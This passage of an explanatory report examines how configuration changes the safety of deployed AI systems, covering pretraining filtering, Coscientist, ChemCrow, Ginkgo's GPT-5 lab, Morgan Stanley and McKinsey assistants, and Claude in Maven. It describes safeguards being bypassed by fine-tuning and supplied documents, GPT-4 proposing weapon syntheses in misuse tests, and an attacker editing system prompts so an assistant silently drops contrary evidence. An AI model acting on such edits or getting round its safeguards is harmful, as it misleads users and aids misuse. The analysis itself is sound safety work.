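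Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and might have got the researchers banned. They expect real deployments to use much larger commercial models, so many deployers would not choose the models they tested. They invite researchers with internal access to commercial models to run the test on them.

All these experiments with documents also used public pages, which the models had probably seen in training. A company's private files might raise the risk by supplying facts the model could not have learned, but most company archives presumably contain little about weapons or violent crime.

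### Hazardous knowledge left out of training

A model that has never learned something dangerous can't reveal it, even if it fails to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents on topics that could help someone cause harm from the training data of some. They measured the effect with questions about related but fairly harmless facts, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

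A simple filter searched for listed terms, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the flagged documents so harmless ones could stay. The strictest version removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two test formats but matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

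The protection was also hard to remove by fine-tuning, which anyone who downloads a model can do. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but filtering was unaffected. Companies that fine-tune models on their own records could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

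Supplying the information in the context bypassed the filter without any training. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking still resisted answering. The two methods therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

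This result doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a hazardous procedure from a manual. O'Brien and colleagues instructed Claude to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in hand, so a model mostly had to find a fact and repeat it. The CL-bench results suggest that applying a long document is much harder, and a model with gaps in its knowledge of biology might struggle more than most, though the study did not test that.

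They also point out that when a search tool can easily find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may not add much. This is reasonable for public text but less reassuring for a restricted archive, which outsiders can't search. The deployer of an agent built on such an archive can at least control who uses it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the same weakness could be useful: a provider could offer everyone a model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for trusted users. Safety would then depend largely on who controls access to the database, and testing the model alone would reveal little about those controls.

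The experiments used small models that were not competitive with others of their size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well filtering would work in a leading commercial model.

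### What tests of the bare model leave out

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) generalise this concern in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They treat a deployed system's behaviour as depending on its configuration and its setting, including the users and whoever oversees them. For example, two clinics could use the same model, but one could return the model's first answer while the other makes it ask about a patient's allergies before answering. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

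The argument is sound, but it shows only that results for a bare model don't establish how a deployed system will behave, which is less than the title might suggest. The rankings from An and colleagues are evidence that those results can still be informative. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that tests of bare models remain useful for what they measure.

The researchers audited eleven benchmarks, then added five more, to see what existing tests cover. None of the 16 scored whether an answer helps the user check it, such as by citing evidence or stating its uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. This gap matters for agents that answer from company files, because an employee may need to know which document a claim came from. The researchers chose the benchmarks and criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that other criteria would have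 produced a different audit.

They then ran three models with four different system prompts on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, which gave 180 transcripts. Two raters who did not know which prompt the model had received scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. One prompt told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of verifying the answer. On the 12 questions that left out important details, this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o's average stayed at 0.33. Llama-4-Scout's fell from 1.25 to 0.50, but the differences between its averages under the four prompts could be due to chance.

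So the same change to the harness can greatly improve one model and do nothing for another. The evidence is thin, with only 12 questions behind each average. The GPT-4o result is also a little odd, because the paper's illustration of this prompt shows GPT-4o stating its confidence and suggesting checks, which would earn full marks. Vishwarupe and colleagues say the illustration does not come from the blinded test, but someone should repeat the test. The test also included no documents or harmful requests, so it did not directly measure refusals.

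Gringras (2026) ran a much larger test in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, with 60,112 scored answers from six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, none of which contained a deployer's private documents. Two of the harnesses, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several cooperating agents, changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. It often dropped the multiple-choice options, so at least some of that fall probably came from the changed question and not from a change in the model's safety.

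The averages hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer using one of the first two harnesses could reasonably start from the bare model's results, but it would still have to check its own model. Gringras recommends testing each configuration and advises against basing deployment decisions on a single combined safety score.

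## A chemistry laboratory's manuals and instruments: Coscientist and its successors

Coscientist, an early and well-documented laboratory agent, used manuals to operate real instruments, whereas benchmarks such as CL-bench mostly mark a model's written answers. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built it in 2023 by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 to the web, instrument manuals and laboratory equipment. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described it that December in *Nature*, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Coscientist is separate from Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

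### How Coscientist worked

A copy of GPT-4 called the Planner receives the user's request and chooses among four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web, reads the pages and returns an answer. DOCUMENTATION searches the instrument manuals. PYTHON runs calculations in an isolated part of the computer, so that faulty code can't damage the rest. EXPERIMENT sends code to the instruments or produces a procedure for a person to follow. If code fails, the Planner receives the error message and can rewrite the code.

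The manual search used ordinary retrieval. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, an earlier preprint by Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), describes how it worked for the OT-2, an Opentrons robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between small wells. The software searched the 14 sections of the robot's programming manual and could give the Planner up to 7,800 tokens from them at once.

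### Two things GPT-4 had to look up

Emerald Cloud Lab, a California company, runs experiments for customers who write their instructions in its own Symbolic Lab Language. Boiko and colleagues describe this language as "currently unknown to the GPT-4 model". They gave Coscientist a guide to the available functions, and it picked the right one. Another copy of GPT-4 then condensed that function's documentation while keeping the code syntax, and the Planner used the shortened version to write a command for a routine chemical measurement. The command ran successfully at Emerald on a standard sample of caffeine.

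Emerald's own software chose most of the technical settings, though, and the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues take the bubble as a sign that cloud laboratories need automated quality control. A tester who checked only whether the agent's code ran would have missed it.

Coscientist also used a heater-shaker, an attachment for the OT-2 that Opentrons released after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. It had to plan and run two standard types of reaction with the chemicals on a plate. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command, so Coscientist searched the manual and corrected the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis confirmed that both intended products had formed. People moved the plates by hand but made none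 of the decisions.

The heater-shaker is better evidence than Emerald's language that a manual can add an ability, because the same model failed the task before it read the manual and succeeded afterwards. This happened only once. The article gives no score for GPT-4 on Emerald's language without the documentation, so readers have to trust that the model didn't already know the language.

Both manuals were public. Opentrons publishes its documentation, and Emerald's guide is on its website. They resemble a company's private files only because GPT-4 apparently hadn't learned them, and a model with more recent training data might already have learned both.

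### How well it did

Most of the other tests were small. In one, the researchers asked several models how to make seven common compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four compounds, and it was the only system to pass on ibuprofen. On two others it scored lower than some models without search, possibly because those compounds are so widely known. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring was subjective.

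In another test, Coscientist had to find out which wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It took measurements and wrote code to analyse them, but needed a hint to consider how different colours absorb light.

A further experiment measured how giving the model a few earlier results affected its search for the reaction conditions with the highest yield. The model had up to 20 attempts, and the researchers looked up the yield of each in a published dataset. They scored each attempt as (y − a) / (m − a), where y is its yield, a is the average yield over all possible conditions and m is the maximum yield. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is no better than the average result of choosing at random.

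In one version, the prompt also contained the yields of ten random combinations. The model made better first guesses with this information, but its best result after 20 attempts was about the same without it. Both versions beat a standard optimisation algorithm. The datasets date from 2018, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training, although the researchers point out that its first guesses would probably have been better if it had.

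### Misuse tests and safeguards

In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues also asked the agent to make controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. In 4 of 11 cases, it proposed a way to make the substance and tried to consult the documentation for carrying it out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after learning more about the substance from a web search. Nobody carried out any of the syntheses.

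Eleven prompts are too few for a reliable refusal rate. The researchers give no figure for GPT-4 without tools, so it is unclear whether the tools weakened its refusals, as documents did in the experiments by An and colleagues. The five late refusals suggest that retrieved text can sometimes lead the model to refuse by revealing what it is dealing with.

The researchers proposed four safeguards:

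- Specialists should review sensitive experiments before they go ahead.
- A separate model should screen for harmful new compounds, which the agent was less likely to recognise than known ones.
- Someone should keep the agent's sources accurate and up to date.
- Access controls and encryption should protect the whole system.

The researchers also considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than instruments simply connected to the internet. Whoever runs the agent or the laboratory would be responsible for most of this work, although the researchers also called on OpenAI and other developers to strengthen their models' safeguards.

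Boiko and colleagues withheld Coscientist's full code and prompts for safety reasons until the United States regulates such systems. This probably gives limited protection, because they also write that others could reproduce the outcomes with existing agent software. The journal's reviewers had access to a working version, so people outside the team could check the paper's claims.

### ChemCrow and its graders

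ChemCrow appeared in the same month as the Coscientist preprint. It connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search, reaction-planning software, safety checks and a robotic laboratory at IBM. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. When IBM's system found a fault in a procedure, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the system accepted it.

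The peer-reviewed version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), claims that "new capabilities emerge" when GPT-4 has these tools. It also acknowledges that a person with access could use the tools one at a time, "with likely the same result". Both can be true, because ChemCrow might only make the work more convenient for a trained chemist but might let someone who couldn't use the tools without help do a task they otherwise couldn't.

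Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks. They strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks, and rated its chemistry as more accurate. But when the researchers had another copy of GPT-4 grade the answers, it rated GPT-4 without tools higher. According to the preprint's abstract, this grader could not distinguish clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's.

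Bran and colleagues think the automated grader gave high marks to fluent answers that looked complete, and lacked the chemistry knowledge to detect their errors. Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement between the grader and the chemists. The researchers prompted the grader to judge only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was right, but asked the chemists to judge whether the chemistry was correct as well. Giving both the same instructions would have been fairer.

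The result is still a warning for deployers who want one model to check another's work. The automated grading in CL-bench agreed well with human checkers, probably because specialists had written down what a correct answer must contain. A grader without that information may reward good writing rather than correct answers.

The comparison somewhat favours ChemCrow, because the researchers designed the tasks to test the use of chemistry tools. GPT-4 without tools did better on some easy tasks that it could answer from memory. The chemists rated the two systems' reasoning about equally, as one would expect, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. This is some evidence that a developer's tests of reasoning remain useful to a deployer, even when they provide little information about the finished agent's accuracy.

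ChemCrow's safeguards include a fixed check that stops the agent if the requested substance is a controlled chemical. One advantage of this check is that it works even when the model wouldn't refuse the request. Bran and colleagues argue that ChemCrow doesn't currently need extensive further measures, because its risks are similar to those of the separate tools. This isn't fully convincing, because they also write that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If it does, a non-expert could pose a greater risk with ChemCrow than with the separate tools.

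### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

Many later systems have also been demonstrations. The review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* describes most uses of language models in catalysis research as proof-of-concept work that relies on curated tools and substantial human oversight.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains cell machinery but no living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

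Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over six rounds. They give project totals of 36,000 mixtures and more than 580 plates, which OpenAI's announcement attributes to the six rounds. The table compares the cheapest mixture with the best earlier one, published by another research group. The new mixture's costs per litre are calculated from the other figures.

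| | Published baseline | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Total cost per litre | $1,676 | about $1,283 |
| Cost per gram, excluding cell extract and DNA | $60 | $26 |

GPT-5 may not be responsible for all of the 40% fall in cost per gram. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure used fixed amounts of them in every reaction, both smaller than in the baseline. These two ingredients seem to account for about $330 of the roughly $390 saved per litre, while GPT-5 mostly varied the other ingredients.

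Using less extract and DNA helps only if the mixture still produces enough protein. In this case, production per litre rose by 27%. GPT-5's choices may have caused the increase, but Ginkgo's staff had also improved the extract and the DNA halfway through. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the other group's published figures, but running that group's recipe with Ginkgo's improved materials would have helped to separate the two explanations.

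It is also unclear how much the supplied documents helped. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 had no access to the web or the other group's paper. Its performance improved sharply in the fourth round, when it gained access to both, but it also got data analysis tools, more detailed results, and better extract and DNA at that point. GPT-5 had proposed several of the important ingredients in the other group's recipe before it had the paper, which suggests that a fair amount of the relevant knowledge came from its training.

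The "autonomous lab" still relied on people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments, so GPT-5 had less freedom in this respect than GPT-4 had in Coscientist. They also prepared and loaded the materials, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 proposed. After GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the large variation between repeats of the same mixture, staff changed some of the stock solutions to make the measurements more consistent. The headline figures came from final tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes.

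Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only 2 of the 480 plates. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with just glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. The low error rate reflects the whole configuration, not GPT-5 alone, because software checked each design before the robots ran it. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check.

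The improvement may not carry over to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, a standard laboratory method detected six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work. According to Ginkgo's announcement, carried by ManufacturingTomorrow, the preprint had not yet been peer reviewed, and scientists can order the improved mixture from Ginkgo.

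### What OpenAI could have tested beforehand

The Coscientist and ChemCrow papers list no author as an OpenAI employee. In the Ginkgo project, OpenAI staff ran the model's side of the experiment, so the developer could see the designs, errors and laboratory results. OpenAI writes that the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

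OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an outside tester who, before the model's release, connected GPT-4 to literature search, molecule search and software for planning chemical reactions. This setup was fairly similar to ChemCrow. Other testers who asked GPT-4 for information relevant to weapons found that it could save hours of research, but that its answers were often vague or wrong, especially when they requested instructions with several steps.

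Testing GPT-4 without manuals would probably have underestimated what Coscientist could do, since the agent got the heater-shaker command wrong until it looked it up. OpenAI could have tested for this ability without predicting which laboratory would use its model. It could have given GPT-4 a manual for an invented instrument and checked whether it could find the right function, write the code and correct its mistakes. A good result would have been a reasonable warning that something like Coscientist was possible.

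Such a test could not have shown whether Emerald would notice an air bubble or block a dangerous request, or whether Ginkgo's software would catch a badly designed plate. To find that out, a developer has to test the model together with the laboratory's equipment and checks. OpenAI did this with Ginkgo, but it would be hard to do for every customer.

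## Two firms' internal assistants: Morgan Stanley and McKinsey

Coscientist worked largely from public manuals, but Morgan Stanley, an American bank, and McKinsey, a consultancy, have built assistants that are useful mainly because they draw on the bank's old software and the consultancy's archive, which outsiders can't get. Much less is public about how well these assistants work than about Coscientist, and almost all the figures come from the two firms or, in McKinsey's case, from a security company that got into its system.

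### Morgan Stanley's old code

Banks still depend on programs written decades ago in languages such as Cobol, which fewer and fewer developers can read. *How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems* (Bousquette, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes DevGen.AI, a tool that Morgan Stanley built on OpenAI's GPT models and introduced in January 2025. It turns old code into a plain-English specification of what the code does, so that any developer can write a modern program without knowing the old language. The tool can also find the code that a regulator asks about and translate small sections directly.

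Mike Pizzi, the bank's head of technology and operations, told Bousquette that commercial tools were excellent at writing modern code but often weaker on old languages and on languages customised for one company. A model can learn some Cobol from public examples, but IBM Research's *IBM at ICSE 2026* (2026) notes that Cobol applications are typically proprietary, so their code isn't available for training. A language that only one bank uses may be missing from the training data altogether, so the model would need the bank's own material to understand it. Pizzi accepted that commercial products might catch up.

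According to Bousquette, the bank was able to "train the tool on its own code base". This could mean that the bank fine-tuned the model or, more loosely, that it let the model look things up in the bank's code. When OpenAI releases a better model, the bank would have to repeat any fine-tuning but could connect the same searchable files to the new model.

Pizzi said that by June 2025 the tool had reviewed nine million lines of code and saved developers 280,000 hours. That is a little under two minutes a line, or about 31 hours for a thousand-line program, which is believable for a developer new to the code. But the figure depends on the bank's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand, and Bousquette doesn't report how the bank made that estimate. If it includes code that nobody would have documented without the tool, the hours counted for that code weren't saved.

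Neither figure measures accuracy. If a specification leaves out one exception in how a program calculates interest, a developer who can't read Cobol will write a tidy modern program with the same omission. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) describes why this matters for government systems, which may contain decades of laws and regulations that the new version has to apply consistently enough to stand up in court.

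People check DevGen.AI's work, partly because its full translations don't make good use of the newer language. Clumsy code is fairly easy for a modern developer to spot. Checking a specification is harder, because only the few people who can still read the original code can compare the two. The bank could avoid some of this difficulty by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. It could also make small changes to the old code that don't affect its meaning, such as renaming a variable, and see whether the specification changes. IBM's researchers have developed a library of such changes for Cobol. Bousquette doesn't report whether Morgan Stanley uses either method, though banking rules on validating models may require tests that the bank doesn't publish.

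By February 2026 the bank had modernised roughly 16 million lines of code with the tool, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem*. Newer AI models had also let the bank automate parts of the translation, so at least some of the tool's improvement came from better general models rather than from the bank's private code.

The tool also does more now. Foundry's *DevGen.AI* (2026), which advertises a conference session by the bank, describes it as an "agentic" platform with more than 600 uses in production, including testing and operational workflows. An agent that acts on working systems needs closer supervision than a tool that writes descriptions for developers to read, so the checks used in early 2025 may no longer be enough.

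A developer can help test and adjust a customer's configuration when both sides want it to. OpenAI reports working closely with Morgan Stanley to improve how a separate assistant, used by the bank's financial advisers, searches a growing library. A Morgan Stanley executive says the assistant went from handling 7,000 questions to "effectively" any question from 100,000 documents. This describes how much material the assistant covers and doesn't give an error rate.

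### A question's path through Lilli

McKinsey launched its assistant, Lilli, in 2023. McKinsey's *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool* describes an archive of more than 40 sources that would hold over 100,000 documents and interview transcripts. Hundreds of employees curate the material and remove confidential details about clients. Before Lilli, even senior consultants typically took two weeks to find the right research and experts at the start of a project.

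Josh Sternberg, a partner who works with life sciences companies, wanted an example of a company that makes a product very precisely. He would normally have thought of drug companies or jet engine makers. Lilli suggested a device that measures paint thickness, which he found unexpected but apt.

A question like his passes through several companies' models. The main steps below come from what Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told The Stack in early 2025, and the added details come from McKinsey's own accounts. The design may have changed since.

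1. Before anyone asks a question, OpenAI's embedding models index the archive, and its general model GPT-4o adds descriptive labels that help the search.
2. When a question arrives, Lilli has to work out what the consultant wants. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* reports that the firm trained five small models to interpret requests and make the answers more relevant. Another layer of software chooses which model should handle the request.
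3. Lilli searches the archive by meaning and by keyword. A search by meaning can find the paint gauge even if its document never mentions precise manufacturing, while a keyword search is better for an exact name.
4. A model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, re-ranks the results so that the most useful passages come first.
5. McKinsey's own filter checks the top passages for relevance and drops the weaker ones.
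6. A general model writes the answer from the remaining passages and cites the documents they came from.

Erik Roth, who leads Lilli's development, said on McKinsey's podcast that Lilli is "not a RAG" system but a combination of many technologies. Most of the archive still appears to reach the model through retrieval. Roth also recalls asking, "What if we train it on our own information?" He may be using "train" loosely, which is a reason to be careful with the word in Morgan Stanley's case too.

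McKinsey uses the small models and the routing layer because it found that no single general model handled its material well enough. McKinsey's *Five lessons from Lilli's development* gives the example of the word "impact", which means something different to a consultant than to someone who works for a car manufacturer. Cost was another reason, because a large model is wasteful for simple requests.

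Testing each supplier's model separately would not show how often the whole system gives a good answer. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, the re-ranker keeps 95% of those passages, the filter keeps 95% of what remains, and the general model uses 95% of the rest correctly. The overall rate is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%, though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but errors accumulate in any chain of this kind. Later steps can partly make up for earlier ones, for example when the re-ranker moves a good passage up from fortieth place, but they can't recover a passage that the search never found.

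OpenAI and Cohere could each test their own step on public documents. In its accounts, McKinsey doesn't mention either company testing the complete system. Only McKinsey had both the archive and consultants who could judge the answers.

McKinsey also found that a fault can come from a step that involves no AI supplier. Early in the rollout, its engineers changed how they split documents into passages, and Lilli began to make things up. They paused deployment to fix the problem. McKinsey doesn't give the number of wrong answers or explain exactly what went wrong, but this is good evidence that the configuration is what needs testing. Only the document splitting had changed, so repeating the developer's tests on the general model would have shown nothing unusual.

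In another case, the model that interprets requests misunderstood them because the engineers were wrong about how consultants classify information. McKinsey responded by adding quality checks and clarifying who was responsible for approving each stage.

### McKinsey's own tests

McKinsey gave an early version of Lilli to 200 employees for nearly a month, then opened it to the rest of the firm in stages. New features still go to small groups first. McKinsey reports that answer quality improved by 52% and 32% between successive weeks of the first trial. Together these would mean that quality doubled, but that is hard to interpret without the starting point or the scoring method. A doubled score could mean going from 20% to 40% correct, or from 45% to 90%.

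McKinsey describes a more informative blind comparison in a footnote. Scorers rated work by people with and without Lilli on a five-point scale for accuracy, richness of content and distinctiveness, without knowing who had used it. The design is sensible and similar to the trials with doctors, but the footnote doesn't give the tasks or the number of participants, so outsiders can't judge how far to rely on the comparison.

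McKinsey also reports that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli about a year after launch, and that employees sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month and reported saving up to 30% of their time when searching for and combining knowledge. Busy consultants probably wouldn't keep using a tool that didn't help, so their use of it is some evidence that Lilli is useful, but much weaker evidence that its answers are right. The 30% is a best case, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved.

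None of these results separates the value of the archive from the value of the general model. For example, a general model without any McKinsey documents might also have suggested Sternberg's paint gauge, since an analogy of this kind doesn't depend on confidential information. But it could not have pointed him to an internal report or to a colleague who knew the company.

McKinsey could measure the difference fairly easily. Shibu reports in *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints* that employees may use ChatGPT but may enter confidential client data only into Lilli. The firm could therefore give one group of consultants Lilli, another a general model and a third neither, and give all three the same tasks from past projects with the client details removed. If the Lilli group did no better than the group with the general model, the archive would be adding less than the firm believes.

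Lilli's citations let a consultant who doubts an answer open the document behind it. But the consultant can't tell from a citation whether the search missed a more recent report with the opposite conclusion.

### What a security failure revealed

The most detailed public description of Lilli's size came from a break-in in February 2026, when CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used its own AI agent to attack McKinsey. The agent got in through an ordinary web-application flaw, and CodeWall says that within two hours it could read and change the entire production database. CodeWall told McKinsey the next day and went public on 9 March, after McKinsey had fixed the flaw.

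The figures below all come from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

| What CodeWall counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million |
| Document passages for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| Files passing through outside AI services | 1.1 million |
| Files with details in the database | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| OpenAI vector stores (searchable indexes of embeddings) | more than 266,000 |
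| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model |

CodeWall's numbers are plausible, although it was looking for customers and had an interest in making the discovery sound large. An archive of 100,000 documents would produce 3.68 million passages at about 37 per document, which is reasonable for long reports. At 500,000 prompts a month, with one reply to each, Lilli would have accumulated about 31 million messages by the time of the break-in, and its use was growing. The 57,000 accounts exceed the roughly 43,000 employees CodeWall gives for the firm, but some may belong to people who have left. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended CodeWall's article before publication. That makes a gross error less likely, but it doesn't mean McKinsey confirmed the figures.

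The 266,000 vector stores are more surprising, because a firm needs only one index, or a handful, to search a shared archive. CodeWall links these stores to the path documents took from upload to retrieval, so many of them probably held files that employees had added for their own projects. The stores and the 384,000 assistants, almost seven per account, suggest that employees were making their own configurations in Lilli. Some of the assistants may be duplicates or abandoned experiments, but if even one in a hundred had its own instructions and documents and was in regular use, McKinsey would have had nearly 4,000 configurations to test.

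Some of this material also passed through the suppliers' services, but processing files is very different from testing the system. A company can process a million files without anyone there looking at them or knowing what a correct answer about them would be.

McKinsey told The Stack that it confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had "identified no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

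McKinsey's statement seems to conflict with CodeWall's account of millions of exposed conversations about strategy and client work, but both could be true. CodeWall describes what its agent could reach, and says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the problem. It could have counted messages without opening them. McKinsey's statement is about client information, so it doesn't rule out access to employee information, and CodeWall says its agent read employees' search histories. The statement's reliability also depends on the records the investigators had. McKinsey doesn't dispute CodeWall's counts in the statement.

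We can learn little about the quality of Lilli's AI models from the break-in. Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, told The Stack that it "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". Even a perfect score on a developer's safety tests would not have protected Lilli. Testing the finished system isn't always enough either, since according to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

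### Why editable prompts matter

CodeWall says its agent could change the database that held Lilli's system prompts. The prompts set how Lilli answered questions, when it cited sources and what it refused. CodeWall doesn't claim that anyone rewrote them, but someone with the same access could have done so and altered Lilli's answers to consultants across the firm, without changing the model or the rest of the software.

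Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* refers to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall's own figure covers prompts and model configurations together, so the number of writable prompts may be smaller. The risk doesn't depend much on the exact number, because one prompt can affect every conversation that uses it.

Suppose one of Lilli's prompts includes instructions to cite sources and to mention any evidence against its conclusion, and an attacker deletes the second instruction. Lilli would still give consultants fluent answers with genuine citations, but it would tend to leave out the contrary evidence. Few consultants would notice, since each source they opened would support what Lilli had written. OpenAI's published tests of its model and McKinsey's earlier tests of Lilli would still be accurate for what they tested, but neither would show how Lilli behaves with the altered prompt.

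Vishwarupe and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same system prompt, so an attacker couldn't be sure of getting the intended result. A model may also refuse an obviously harmful instruction. But its safety training gives it little reason to refuse one to leave out caveats or prefer one supplier, because many legitimate companies ask for similar things.

Some of CodeWall's warnings go further than its evidence. It says an attacker could have made Lilli ignore access controls by editing the prompts. That would work only if the prompts enforced those controls. If the software checks a consultant's permissions before it searches, the model never receives documents the consultant isn't allowed to see, so changing its prompt can't make it reveal them. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but many databases can record every change if their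 owners turn that feature on. CodeWall doesn't explain how it knows what McKinsey recorded.

Honest edits need testing as well. An employee who shortens a prompt to get briefer answers may remove an important exception, just as McKinsey's engineers caused hallucinations by changing how they split documents. McKinsey advises teams to measure the effect of each new version. A deployer can also store a digital fingerprint of the prompts it last tested and have the software check the live prompts against it before each conversation. A mismatch would reveal an untested edit by an employee or an attacker, as long as the attacker couldn't also change the stored fingerprint.

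## A model on classified military networks: Claude in the Maven system

Anthropic could not see the work its model Claude did once the US military ran it on classified networks, whereas OpenAI's staff watched GPT-5 at work in Ginkgo's laboratory and some of the files in McKinsey's Lilli passed through its suppliers' services. We know about Anthropic's position because the company and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, spent much of 2026 in court over whether Anthropic was a risk to national security.

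### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by Palantir, an American software company. It takes in data from multiple sources, identifies points of military interest and speeds up targeting decisions, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report from March 2026. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) describes Claude as analysing the battlefield data that Maven collects. Scientific American describes a more limited role, in which Claude summarises information for the military but "can't pull a trigger".

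Much of the data is classified, and these reports describe it only in general terms. As a hypothetical example, an analyst checking whether a warehouse holds missiles might have a satellite image, an informant's report and shipping records in different systems. Software like Maven brings them together, and a language model can summarise them. If the summary leaves out a note that the informant is unreliable, the analyst may recommend the warehouse as a target.

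In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks and has supported the military since June 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic supplies only the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that the system used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude.

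Maven also differed between services. In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that his service would not use Claude in its version of Maven, in line with new Pentagon guidance (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). A test of the Army's version would therefore have been a poor guide to the Marines' version.

### Venezuela and Iran

Official documents show that the military used Claude in operations. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in an April order that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Most information about specific operations comes from the press.

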